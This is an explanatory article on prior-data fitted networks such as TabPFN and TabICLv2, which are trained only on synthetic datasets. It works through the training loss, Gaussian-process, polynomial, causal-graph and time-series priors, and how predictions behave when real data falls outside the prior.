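# Models Trained Only on Synthetic Functions and Their Transfer to Real Data

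## How a model trained on invented functions predicts real data

Most prediction models learn from examples of the thing they will later predict. A bank that wants to forecast defaults, for example, fits a model to its own past loans. Since about 2021, researchers have built a different kind of model, trained entirely on invented data. They write a program that generates millions of datasets, each from a randomly chosen function, and train a single neural network on them. They then freeze the network's weights, and anyone can apply it to a real table. Such a network is usually called a prior-data fitted network, or PFN. The program is its synthetic prior, because it defines a probability distribution over datasets, producing some kinds often, some rarely and some never. Pretraining is the one-time training on datasets drawn from that prior.

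A network trained this way can learn a procedure for predicting the labels of unlabelled rows from labelled ones, and it can apply that procedure to a table of loans without having learned any facts about loans. How well the procedure transfers depends in large part on how closely the function behind the real table, which nobody knows, resembles the invented ones.

One reason to train on invented data is that suitable real data is scarce. Language models can learn from plentiful web text, where a word means roughly the same thing everywhere, but tables have no comparable source. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that the same value can mean quite different things in two tables, and that 76% of the datasets on the benchmarking site OpenML have fewer than 10,000 rows. Invented tables take only computing time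 to produce, raise no privacy or copyright problems, and cannot contain rows from a benchmark later used to test the model. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that this kind of test-data leakage is already a serious problem among time-series models pretrained on real data.

The training scheme predates the use of invented data alone. In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) trained a network to fill in a curve from a few of its points. At every step they drew a new curve from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. But they also trained the same kind of network on real images of digits and faces, and they did not claim that its predictions obeyed Bayes' rule for any prior. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021)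 introduced the PFN, which is trained on data from a prior that the developer writes down, and proved what such a network approximates. The real tables they tested it on had thirty labelled rows each. *TabPFN*, by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), handled up to 1,000 rows of numerical data, with a prior that drew on random structural causal models (directed graphs in which a function computes each variable from its parents, usually with noise). The 2025 version handled 10,000 rows, with categories and missing values, and TabPFN-2.5 handled 100,000. *TabPFN-3* (2026), from Prior Labs, the company that now develops the model, reaches a million, still with no real data in pretraining. Competitors also pretrain only on synthetic data. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe one such model in *TabICLv2*, and *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation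 Models* (2026) lists several more, among them TabFM, which learned from hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets.

### One training step

The smallest complete example is a teaching model that Philipp Singer built for Prior Labs' documentation. To make one of its training tables, the program draws 50 rows of three inputs each from a standard normal distribution. It then draws a function, here a small neural network with random depth, width and weights, passes each row through it, and adds noise to the outputs. Finally, it labels the rows by dividing the noisy outputs into two or three classes at random thresholds and shuffling the class numbers.

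Next the program hides some of the labels. The rows that keep their labels form the context, and the rest are the query rows. The network being trained (a different one from the small random network that made the labels) receives the whole table, minus the hidden labels, and outputs a probability for each class at each query row. The program scores these probabilities against the hidden labels and adjusts the trained network's weights slightly to improve the score. Each step uses 50 new tables, so 2,000 steps use 100,000 tables and take about four minutes on a good laptop.

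Because no function is ever repeated, memorising particular tables does not help. The model can lower its score on the next batch only by getting better, in general, at using context rows to predict query rows. Adapting to a new dataset by taking its labelled examples as input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture that language models also use. In a transformer, each item's representation draws on those of other items through weighted averages, a mechanism called attention. In a PFN, the context rows attend to one another, and each query row attends only to the context rows, so one prediction cannot influence another. The large models use the same training loop at a larger scale. Hollmann and colleagues trained the first TabPFN on 18,000 batches of 512 datasets, a little over nine million datasets, in 20 hours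 on eight consumer graphics cards. The 2025 version used around 100 million datasets.

### The loss and its minimiser

Write D for the context, x for the inputs of a query row, y for its hidden label, and q(y | x, D) for the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss is the expected negative log-probability,

ℓ = E[ −log q(y | x, D) ],

where the average runs over datasets drawn from the synthetic prior. A network that assigns probability 1 to the true label incurs a loss of zero at that row. At probability 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

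Now fix one context and one query input. The hidden label is still uncertain, partly because of noise and partly because many functions fit the same context. Over all the datasets in the prior that contain exactly this context and this query, the label follows some distribution p(y | x, D). This is the posterior predictive distribution: the distribution of an unseen label given the context, averaged over every function the prior allows, with each function weighted by its prior probability times its fit to the context. For this one context the expected loss splits into two parts,

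E[ −log q ] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The first part, the entropy of p, is the uncertainty that remains whatever the network predicts. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible q is p itself. The same holds for every other context, so a network that always outputs the posterior predictive distribution minimises the whole average. Müller and colleagues give a short proof of this.

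A biased coin illustrates the principle. If the true probability of heads is 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611, the lowest possible. Forecasting 0.5 gives 0.693, and forecasting 0.9 gives 0.765.

Different losses can train a network to predict the distribution of a numerical label y. Müller and colleagues divide the range of y into bins and treat the bins as classes. Qu and colleagues instead train their network to predict 999 quantiles of y using the pinball loss, which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true quantile.

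All of this holds at the minimum of the training loss, which a real network may not reach. Where researchers can compute the exact answer, the trained network often comes very close. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on curves from a fixed Gaussian process, for which a formula gives the exact posterior predictive distribution. The network's means and confidence bands were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as the number of training datasets grew. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar result in a different estimation problem, with a prior over a handful of candidate distributions. But the approximation fails on some simple priors. Müller, Reuter and colleagues trained the original architecture on coins of unknown bias and then gave it contexts consisting only of heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct probability of another head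 is 3/4 after two heads and 11/12 after ten. The network could not reproduce this change because it could not count identical examples. It averaged over them, and the average of ten identical entries equals the average of two.

### A worked example with three lines

Suppose the synthetic prior contains only three functions. Half of the invented datasets come from the line y = x, a quarter from y = 2x and a quarter from y = 1. Every label has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A user supplies three labelled points, (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and wants a prediction at x = 3.

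With this noise, the likelihood of the context under each line is proportional to exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of squared errors. For y = x the errors are 0, 1 and 1, so S = 2. For y = 2x they are 0, 0 and −1, so S = 1. For the flat line they are −1, 1 and 2, so S = 6. Multiplying each likelihood by the line's prior and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the weights (rounded here to three places).

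| Line | Prior | S | exp(−S/2) | Prior × fit | Weight | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0.50 | 2 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.529 | 3 |
| y = 2x | 0.25 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.152 | 0.436 | 6 |
| y = 1 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 1 |

The posterior predictive distribution at x = 3 is a mixture of three bell curves, centred on 3, 6 and 1, with these weights. Its mean is about 4.24, a value that none of the three lines predicts, and its standard deviation is about 1.9, nearly twice that of the noise. Although y = 2x fits the points better, y = x still has the largest weight because its prior probability was twice that of y = 2x. A fourth point at (3, 6) would raise the weight of y = 2x to almost 99%.

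A PFN trained on this prior doesn't carry out these steps explicitly. Its training data contain many contexts that look roughly like the user's three points, and about 53% of those contexts came from y = x and 44% from y = 2x. To minimize its average loss on the hidden labels, the network has to spread its output probability in the same proportions. A neural network is unnecessary for three lines, because the sum is easy to do by hand. Nobody can do the sum for a prior over millions of random causal graphs, but it is still easy to draw samples from that prior, and the training loop needs only samples.

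### What happens to the real data

When a user applies a frozen PFN to a real table, the labelled rows serve as the context and the unlabelled rows as the query, and one pass through the network produces the predictions. This is commonly called zero-shot prediction, meaning that the weights are not updated on the new dataset. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies TabPFN this way, with labelled compounds as the context.

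A model described by this term still needs real labels. In the three-line example, an empty context leaves the weights at one half, one quarter and one quarter, so the prediction is just an average over the prior. Everything specific about the real problem comes from the labelled rows. The software can also include some fitting to real data. TabPFN-3 rescales the columns of the user's table before the network receives them, and for tables of more than 100,000 rows, Prior Labs also fits a small tree model to a subsample to choose which columns to pass on.

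Real data can also influence the design of the prior. Müller and colleagues used six real datasets, separate from their test sets, to choose the prior behind their best tabular model, and compared this to choosing the range of settings for an ordinary hyperparameter search. Qu and colleagues developed their prior mostly without such feedback, partly because they feared overfitting to the validation datasets, but they still compared versions of their model on 60 real datasets. Müller, Reuter and colleagues write that a PFN leaves "no possibility for data leakage", which is true of the weights but too strong for the whole process. A developer who keeps whichever prior scores best on familiar benchmarks passes on some information about them, though far less than training on the test rows would.

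Some models with similar names are not trained only on synthetic data. RealTabPFN-2.5 continues training on real tables after its synthetic phase, and TabDPT pretrains on real datasets from the start, so their results do not show how well synthetic training works alone.

### Three ways for real data to be out of distribution

"Out of distribution" covers several kinds of mismatch between a real dataset and the synthetic prior, and a model can predict well under one kind but fail under another.

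The function itself may lie outside the prior. If the user's points in the example had come from a parabola, no amount of context could have given the parabola any weight, because its prior probability was zero. Statisticians call a prior misspecified when it cannot generate the process behind the real data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) says that misspecification may cause both inaccurate and badly calibrated predictions for lenders, and concludes that only tests on credit data can settle whether a synthetic prior transfers to them. A trained network sometimes handles functions outside the prior better than the exact Bayesian calculation does. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, a paper from 2023, compares the two when the prior is a finite list of regression tasks, like the list of three lines.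 With a short list, the exact Bayesian predictor did poorly on tasks that were not on it. At intermediate list lengths, the trained transformer did significantly better than the exact predictor on such tasks, so departing from Bayes' rule helped it there.

A second mismatch is in properties of the data other than the function, such as the scale of the inputs, the kind of noise, and the number of rows or columns. In these cases the network may fail even though the exact calculation still works. Bayes' rule for three lines works as well at x = 300 as at x = 3, but a network trained only on inputs between −3 and 3 has had no training signal at 300. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) tests this by multiplying the inputs by a constant. The transformer was somewhat robust to factors of 0.33, 0.5 and 2, but not to much larger ones, and the exact posterior mean was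 less sensitive to the change.

For a very simple network the reason is visible in the algebra. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a single layer of linear attention trained on linear functions y = wx. With a long context, and with one input variable centred on zero, its prediction is roughly the query input, times the average of x·y over the context, divided by the variance of the training inputs. The average of x·y is w times the variance of the context inputs. If the two variances agree they cancel, and what remains is the correct answer, w times the query input. If the real inputs are three times as large as those in training, the context variance is nine times as large, and so is the prediction relative to the correct one. The training variance is frozen into the weights, and the context cannot correct it. (Rescaling every column beforehand, as practical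 systems do, removes this particular error, though it does not remove a difference in the shape of the distribution.)

Models can sometimes handle larger tables than those they trained on. Hollmann and colleagues trained the first TabPFN on tables of at most 1,024 rows and were surprised to find that it still generalised when given up to 5,000 training rows. Singer's teaching model had mixed results. It trained only on tables with three columns, yet it matched or beat logistic regression fitted to each of the classic iris, wine and breast cancer datasets, the last of which has 30 columns. On a fourth dataset, 1,055 molecules with 41 descriptors each and a label for whether they biodegrade readily, logistic regression did far better. The model's score there peaked early in pretraining and then drifted down while its loss on synthetic tables kept improving. Singer attributes this to the prior,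 which never produces skewed counts, indicator columns or so many rows. That seems likely, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these features from one another or from the effect of an unfamiliar function. The number of columns cannot fully explain the poor result, because the model did well on the breast cancer data.

In the remaining case, the query rows come from a different distribution than the context rows. For example, a lender might use last year's applicants to predict next year's, or a chemist might use measurements of small molecules to predict the properties of large ones. The ordinary training loop doesn't include such shifts, because it draws all the rows of an invented table the same way and splits them into context and query rows at random. In the linear setting the shift is harmless, because the query input enters the formula only as a multiplier and the learned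 line extends to any input. With richer priors, the context often doesn't determine the function's values far from the context inputs. Even the three lines, which lie between 1 and 2 at x = 1, range from 1 to 20 at x = 10. A PFN's predictions in such a region depend heavily on the prior and on whether pretraining included tasks of this kind. Prior Labs added such tasks to TabPFN-3's pretraining, with some invented tables whose mechanisms change over time and others whose query rows require extrapolation.

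## What Gaussian-process, polynomial and other priors assume

Unlike the prior with three lines, practical priors contain infinitely many functions, so nobody can list each function with its probability. But the code that generates the functions is often short, and for the simplest generators a little algebra shows which functions are common, rare or impossible.

### Gaussian processes and their kernels

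Two things define a Gaussian process. The mean function gives the average value at each input over all draws, and most generators set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and it determines almost everything about what the draws look like. A common choice is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

*Principled Data Generation for MetaBBO via Active Task Selection* (2026) explains that σ controls the scale of the values and the length scale ℓ controls smoothness. If σ = 1, the covariance equals the correlation, which is 0.61 for two inputs one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. So if a draw has the value 2 at some input, its value one length scale away has a mean of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length scales away, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation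 is almost exactly 1, nearly the same as without the observation.

To sample a function, a program chooses a set of inputs and evaluates the kernel for every pair, which gives a covariance matrix K. It then finds a triangular matrix L such that LLᵀ = K, draws a vector z of independent standard normal numbers, and outputs Lz. For two inputs one length scale apart, the first value is z₁ and the second is 0.61z₁ + 0.80z₂. The output is the function's values at the chosen inputs, not a formula. Finding L is slow for many inputs because the computation grows with the cube of their number. Qu and colleagues avoid this step by adding up 256 random cosine waves, which gives approximately the same distribution.

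Fixing the length scale ℓ also fixes how much the functions wiggle. An RBF draw crosses its mean once every πℓ on average, so between −3 and 3 it crosses about twice if ℓ = 1 and about 19 times if ℓ = 0.1. The effect of a given length scale also depends on the number of inputs. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and ℓ = 0.5, the correlation between points at a typical distance is 0.51 with two inputs but 0.001 with twenty, so with twenty inputs one observation provides almost no information about most of the function.

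For this reason, developers usually draw the length scale at random for each function. ExPT, a model that proposes promising designs from a few tested ones, varies both σ and ℓ. In *ZEROSHOTOPT*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues (2025) also vary the type of kernel, using functions with 2 to 20 inputs. Such a prior is a mixture of many Gaussian processes, so a network trained on it has to estimate the length scale from the context. Meindl and colleagues concede that Gaussian processes "may not perfectly represent real-world function spaces".

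Other kernels produce very different functions. In the table below, r is the distance between the inputs divided by ℓ, and p is the period. The periodic and linear formulas are those in *Chronos* (2024), which introduced a time-series generator built from such kernels.

| Kernel | k(x, x′) | A typical draw |
|---|---|---|
| RBF | exp(−r²/2) | A very smooth, wandering curve that never settles into a repeating pattern |
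| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r) | A wandering curve with a slope everywhere, though the slope itself changes roughly |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | exp(−r) | A jagged but unbroken curve |
| Periodic | exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)) | A smooth pattern that repeats exactly every p |
| Linear | σ² + xx′ | A straight line with random slope and intercept |

RBF and Matérn draws behave differently at short distances. Across a gap of 0.01 length scales, the change in an RBF draw has a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.14 for a Matérn draw with ν = 1/2. Halving the gap halves the typical change in the RBF draw, so the ratio of change to gap approaches a finite slope as the gap shrinks. In the Matérn draw, halving the gap reduces the typical change only by a factor of 1.4, so the ratio grows without limit.

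Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any such distance-based kernel corresponds to a mixture of waves of different frequencies ω. If the strength of the high frequencies falls as ω^−q, then in d dimensions the draws have just under (q − d)/2 derivatives, provided that q is more than 2d. (A fractional number of derivatives has a precise meaning, but here it can be read as a measure of smoothness.) For a Matérn kernel in one dimension, (q − d)/2 equals ν, so draws with ν = 3/2 have one derivative but not two. The RBF kernel's high frequencies fall off faster than any power, so its draws have derivatives of every order.

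None of these kernels can produce a jump. With an RBF kernel and σ = ℓ = 1, a rise of 1 between inputs 0.01 apart is a 100-standard-deviation event.

### Polynomials with random coefficients

A cubic prior draws four coefficients for

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³.

If the coefficients of a cubic polynomial f are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the prior variance of f(x) is 1 + x² + x⁴ + x⁶. This is 1 at x = 0, 4 at x = 1, 85 at x = 2 and over a million at x = 10.

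If the coefficients are also normally distributed, this prior is itself a Gaussian process. The values of f at any finite set of inputs are weighted sums of the same four normal variables, so they are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance is

k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ + (xx′)² + (xx′)³.

Uniform coefficients with the same variance would give the same covariances, but the function values would no longer be Gaussian. The kernel is a sum of four terms, each a power of x times the same power of x′, so it has finite rank, in this case 4. The covariance matrix for 100 inputs also has rank 4, so four noise-free points determine the other 96. An RBF kernel does not have finite rank, and any finite number of points leaves some freedom everywhere else, although very little between close neighbours.

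The RBF kernel behaves the same way everywhere along the input axis, whereas the polynomial prior depends on where x = 0 is. Its functions are usually small near 0 and large at the edges, with opposite signs at the two edges (the correlation between f(2) and f(−2) is −0.6). Shifting or rescaling the inputs therefore changes which functions are likely under the prior. If a column runs from 0 to 1, the prior variance rises only from 1 to 4, but if it runs from −3 to 3, the variance at the ends is 820 times that in the middle.

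### What each prior predicts beyond the data

These differences matter most outside the range of the context. Suppose the context contains three noise-free points on the line y = x, at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The exact posterior predictive distributions at x > 1 have the following means and standard deviations.

| Prior | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 0.69 ± 0.72 | 0.16 ± 0.99 | 0.01 ± 1.00 |
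| Matérn, ν = 1/2, ℓ = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.93 | 0.14 ± 0.99 | 0.05 ± 1.00 |
| Periodic, p = 4 | 0 ± 0.86 | −1 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Linear, σ = 1 | 2 ± 0 | 3 ± 0 | 4 ± 0 |
| Cubic | 5 ± 4.2 | 15 ± 17 | 34 ± 42 |

The RBF prediction returns to the prior mean within about three length scales, and its uncertainty returns to the prior's. Since developers usually standardise the labels, a prior mean of zero is the average label in the context. The Matérn prediction starts to fall at once. With ν = 1/2, only the last point affects predictions to its right, so the upward trend makes no difference.

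The cubic prediction grows rapidly beyond the three points. Both x and x³ pass through all three, and the prior gives them equal variance, so the posterior mean is halfway between x and x³. The posterior standard deviation grows as fast as the mean, so the predictions here are not overconfident, but they are of little use. A person looking at the points would probably choose the linear prediction, which is also the only one with no uncertainty.

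Mixing priors averages these behaviours unevenly. If half of the training datasets come from the RBF process and half from the cubics, the posterior weights given the three points are 0.66 for the RBF process and 0.34 for the cubics. At x = 4 the mean of the mixture is about 11.6, and nearly all of it comes from the cubics, because the RBF mean there is close to zero.

### Random graphs for tables

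A Gaussian process or polynomial generator makes labels from inputs that must be supplied separately, whereas a structural causal model generates both together. The program assigns random values to the nodes without parents in a random graph and computes the other nodes from them. It then chooses one node as the label and some of the others as input columns.

In such a table, the function that best predicts the label usually differs from the one that generated it. Suppose the severity of an illness, a, affects both a test result x₁ and the length of a hospital stay y, and the stay affects the bill x₂. Let x₁ = a + noise, y = a + noise and x₂ = y + noise, where a and the three noise terms are independent with variance 1. If the table contains only the test result and the bill, the best prediction of the stay is 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂, which gives more weight to the bill even though the bill is an effect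 of the stay. Priors of this kind routinely produce correlated columns, redundant columns and hidden common causes, whereas drawing independent normal inputs and applying a function to them would produce none of these.

The choice of functions in the graph still matters. Random neural networks mostly produce bends and gradual transitions. Decision trees produce flat regions separated by jumps, and beyond the last split a tree's prediction stays constant instead of returning to the mean or growing without bound. Averaging many trees makes the jumps smaller. If the leaves hold independent random values, crossing a split in a single tree typically changes the output by 1.4 times the standard deviation of the whole function. In an average of 128 trees, crossing a split in one of them changes the output by about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the function looks nearly continuous.

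TabICLv2, the model of Qu and colleagues, has one of the most varied published priors. For each table, the program first draws the number of columns (2 to 100) and, for classification, the number of classes. It then draws a graph of 2 to 32 nodes, in which a heavy-tailed random variable gives a few nodes many more connections than the rest. Each node contains a vector for every row. When a node has several parents, the program either joins their vectors and applies one random function, or applies a separate random function to each parent and combines the results by sum, product, maximum or a smooth version of the maximum. The functions come from eight types.

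| Function type | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Neural network | One to three layers with random activations, giving anything from gentle bends to kinks and steps |
| Tree ensemble | Flat regions with edges parallel to the axes, averaged over 1 to 128 trees |
| Nearest centre | Up to 255 irregular regions, with a constant value in each |
| Gaussian process | Wandering surfaces of random smoothness |
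| Linear | Flat planes |
| Quadratic | Parabolas and interactions between pairs of inputs |
| Soft clustering | Plateaus joined by gradual slopes |
| Product | Two functions multiplied, each a tree ensemble, nearest-centre, Gaussian-process, linear or quadratic function |

Even functions of a single type vary widely. In one dimension, the Gaussian-process draws have from about half a derivative to more than nine, by the theorem above. Chaining functions through the graph extends the range further. For example, a quadratic function of a quadratic function is a polynomial of degree four.

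The program also discards tables in which the columns do not help predict the label. It checks that the label shares an ancestor with the columns in the graph, then fits a simple tree model and rejects the table unless the model reliably beats a constant prediction. In the first stage of training, these filters remove roughly 35% of classification tables and 25% of regression tables. The filters are meant to make pretraining more efficient, but they also build in the assumption that every table contains some signal. That assumption is false when a user tries out a column of pure noise.

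Other priors combine similar components in different ways. The one in *Decoupled PFNs* (2026) draws 20% of its functions from an RBF Gaussian process and 80% from structural causal models. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) let networks, trees, Gaussian processes, convolutions and time-lagged equations feed into one another in one graph. They did this because a real table may contain several kinds of relationship at once, such as treatment rules with sharp thresholds alongside smooth biological variation.

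### Trends, seasons and shocks for time series

KernelSynth, the generator in *Chronos*, samples series of 1,024 steps from a Gaussian process with zero mean. For each series it draws between one and five kernels from a bank and combines them one at a time, adding or multiplying at random. The bank contains constant, linear, RBF, periodic, white-noise and rational quadratic kernels, the last of which behaves like a blend of RBF kernels with different length scales. The periodic kernels use 19 possible periods, including 7, 12, 24 and 365 steps. *Chronos* used KernelSynth to supplement real data, with one synthetic series for every nine built from real ones, but later researchers have also trained models on its output alone.

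Adding two kernels gives functions that are the sum of two independent parts, such as a trend and a weekly cycle. Multiplying an RBF kernel by a periodic one gives a cycle whose shape slowly changes. If the RBF length scale is three periods, each cycle has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, 0.61 with the cycle three periods later and 0.01 with the one nine periods later. Multiplying a linear kernel by a periodic one gives a cycle whose swings grow over time, and multiplying two linear kernels gives a quadratic curve.

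Composing kernels does not remove the main limitation of Gaussian processes, which is that the future given the past is Gaussian once the kernel is known. A rise and a fall of the same size from the forecast mean are therefore equally likely. *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses this Gaussian property. Each of its training series is a single Gaussian-process draw, so the distribution of the future has an exact formula. In that formula, the variance depends on the times of the observations but not on their values. A volatile month can widen the next month's forecast only indirectly, by changing the estimate of which kernel produced the series.

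Several groups have extended the recipe. *Reverso* (2026) adds Matérn kernels and, half of the time, a mean with a linear trend. One of the generators in *TempoPFN* (Moroshan, Siems and colleagues, 2025) combines up to six kernels and sometimes adds sharp spikes at the dominant period.

ForecastPFN, an earlier model, instead trains on series generated from a template. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, in which each value is a trend times a seasonal factor times noise. The trend is a straight line multiplied by an exponential curve. The seasonal factor is the product of weekly, monthly and yearly patterns, each made from sine and cosine waves with random weights.

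Because the parts multiply, a 10% weekly swing amounts to 10 units when the level is 100 and 100 units when it is 1,000. This fits sales and web traffic better than it fits temperatures. The parameters stay fixed throughout a series, so the trend can turn at most once, the seasonal pattern never changes, and the level never drifts randomly. Exponential growth can also make values too large. At 1% a day, a series grows 38-fold in a year. To prevent this, Moroshan and colleagues scale the growth rate in their version of the generator to the length and frequency of the series.

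ForecastPFN's training targets leave out the noise, so its loss does not include the scatter of observations around the underlying signal. The previous section's argument about the loss implies that a network trained this way learns to predict the signal.

Oreshkin and colleagues' simulator, SarSim0, starts from SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average), a classical family of forecasting models in which each value depends on earlier values and random shocks. In the simplest case, y_t = φy_{t−1} + ε_t, where ε_t is the new shock. About a third of a shock remains after ten steps if φ = 0.9, but if φ = 1.1, the shock grows 2.6-fold in ten steps and nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred.

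SarSim0 uses up to ten earlier values, and the series can explode in the same way if the coefficients are drawn arbitrarily. The series is stable if the model's poles, complex numbers that play the role of φ, all lie within distance 1 of zero. SarSim0 draws the poles first, at a random angle and a distance of at most 0.9, and then multiplies out a polynomial to get the coefficients. It also accumulates the values over time, so that shocks have lasting effects and both the level and the seasonal pattern can drift.

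The second stage of SarSim0 combines two such series, a fast one and a slow one, to imitate data like hourly traffic, which has a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. It either adds the two series or scales the fast one by the slow one. With a scaling depth of 0.5, the swings of the fast series range from half to one and a half times their normal size.

The last stage applies Poisson, gamma-type or lognormal noise, or none, with equal probability. The noise increases with the level of the series. At the lowest Poisson rate, 0.1, about nine values in ten are zero, as in the sales record of a rarely needed spare part. Lognormal noise occasionally produces very large positive values, which a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would almost never generate.

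### Assumptions outside the function

A prior also covers everything else about a dataset, and some of these choices are easy to overlook because they look like housekeeping.

Priors also make assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) trains a model to find formulas that fit data. Its functions are explicit expressions, but it draws the input columns from a prior for tables, so the columns are correlated and partly redundant, as in real data. Qu and colleagues draw the vectors at nodes without parents from normal, uniform or correlated distributions, then distort them with a random function. They also remove outliers from every numerical column.

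Generators also differ in where the noise comes from. Tables from TabICLv2's prior are noisy because many variables that affect the label never become columns; the prior adds no Gaussian noise at the nodes. The symbolic-regression prior leaves 40% of its datasets free of noise and adds mostly mild noise to the rest, with a few much noisier cases. *Decoupled PFNs* generates a clean function first and adds noise from a separate model, so the amount of noise in each label is known during training. A prior with only clean datasets would teach a network to fit every label exactly, including wrong ones.

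TabICLv2's pretraining includes no missing values. When a real table has gaps, the software fills them with the column mean. This does little harm if the gaps are random, but if people with high incomes tend to leave the income question blank, it fills in an average income for them. Bouadi and colleagues instead simulate gaps that occur at random, gaps that depend on another column, and gaps that depend on the missing value itself.

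Qu and colleagues draw the share of categorical columns uniformly between −0.5 and 1.2 and then clip it to the range 0 to 1, so about 29% of tables start with no categorical columns and 12% with only categorical columns. No column has more than nine categories, so a column of postcodes lies well outside the prior. They draw the number of classes uniformly from 2 to 10, so only about one classification table in nine has two classes before filtering. In TALENT, one of the benchmarks they test on, 120 of 200 classification datasets have two. This mismatch may not matter much, since the context shows how many classes there are, but it does mean that less of the training goes to the most common real case.

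Most priors for tables also make the rows exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the context and query rows never differ systematically. Bouadi and colleagues introduce such a difference by generating some columns that follow the label closely in the context rows but more weakly, or in reverse, in the query rows.

### Features of real data that simple priors omit

Moroshan and colleagues argue that existing generators concentrate on smooth trends and seasonal patterns and neglect the changing volatility, asymmetry in time, and sudden breaks found in real series. This is a fair description of the Gaussian-process and template priors, which also neglect heavy tails.

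Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. A value more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 300 from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example. When a network is trained only on Gaussian noise, such values are so rare that they have almost no effect on the average loss, so training doesn't teach the network to handle them sensibly. Bouadi and colleagues reshape some of their columns to have heavy tails and add occasional gross outliers.

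Some series, such as those from financial markets, alternate between calm and volatile periods. Moroshan and colleagues simulate this with a stochastic differential equation, which describes how a quantity changes over very short intervals. The series keeps moving back towards a target level while random shocks disturb it. The target, the speed of return and the size of the shocks all depend on a hidden state that switches between two values at random times, so the series can suddenly change regime. *Mix, Don't Pick* (Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven generator families, including another standard volatility model, GARCH, in which large shocks make further large shocks more likely.

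Warehouse stock runs down gradually and jumps back up on delivery. Sine waves rise and fall at the same speed, so Moroshan and colleagues add sawtooth waves for patterns like this. They also add step functions for sudden changes of level and isolated spikes for events such as sensor failures. A smooth prior can represent a step only by treating it as noise or by assuming a short length scale, and a short length scale makes forecasts uncertain even where the series is flat. SarSim0 also lacks some of these features. The real monthly series that Oreshkin and colleagues found least like its output typically contain level shifts, changes of slope or isolated spikes.

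Adding a feature to the prior also means choosing how often it occurs. Suppose a level shift would raise a series by two standard deviations, and three values in a row are two standard deviations above the old level. Each value is about 7.4 times as likely under a shift as under ordinary noise. A shift becomes the more likely explanation after one such value if half of the training series contain a shift at that point, but only after all three if one series in a hundred does.

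## What theory says when the real mechanism is outside the prior

Every hand-written prior leaves something out. How much an omission harms prediction depends on whether the prior gives the real mechanism low probability or none. A short derivation covers each case for exact Bayesian prediction. The theory is weaker for trained networks, because pretraining constrains them only on contexts the prior is likely to produce.

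### The cost of a small prior weight

Suppose the prior is a list of mechanisms, each consisting of a function and its noise, and the labels of a real dataset arrive one at a time. Before each label arrives, the posterior predictive distribution assigns a probability to every value it could take. Multiplying the probabilities of the labels that actually arrive gives the joint probability of the whole sequence, which is a weighted sum over the mechanisms:

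P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y₁, …, yₙ).

No term in the sum is negative. If the true mechanism p₀ is on the list with weight w, the sum is therefore at least w p₀(y₁, …, yₙ), and taking negative logarithms gives

−log P(y₁, …, yₙ) ≤ −log p₀(y₁, …, yₙ) + log(1/w).

The left side is the total log loss of the Bayesian predictor. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that used the true mechanism from the start. The Bayesian predictor's total loss is therefore higher by at most log(1/w), however many rows there are. With a weight of one in a million, the excess is at most 13.8 nats (a nat is one unit of log loss with natural logarithms), or 0.014 nats per row over 1,000 rows. In the earlier example with three lines, y = 2x had a weight of 1/4. If it was the true line, the bound is 1.39 nats, and the actual excess on the three points was 0.56 nats.

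The same argument works for whole groups of functions. Suppose we take a prior of straight lines and move 1% of its weight to quadratics. On linear data, the mixture's total loss is at most 0.01 nats higher than that of a prior of lines alone. On quadratic data, it is at most 4.6 nats higher than that of a prior of quadratics alone. An exact Bayesian predictor can therefore cover a rare type of function with little extra loss on the common ones.

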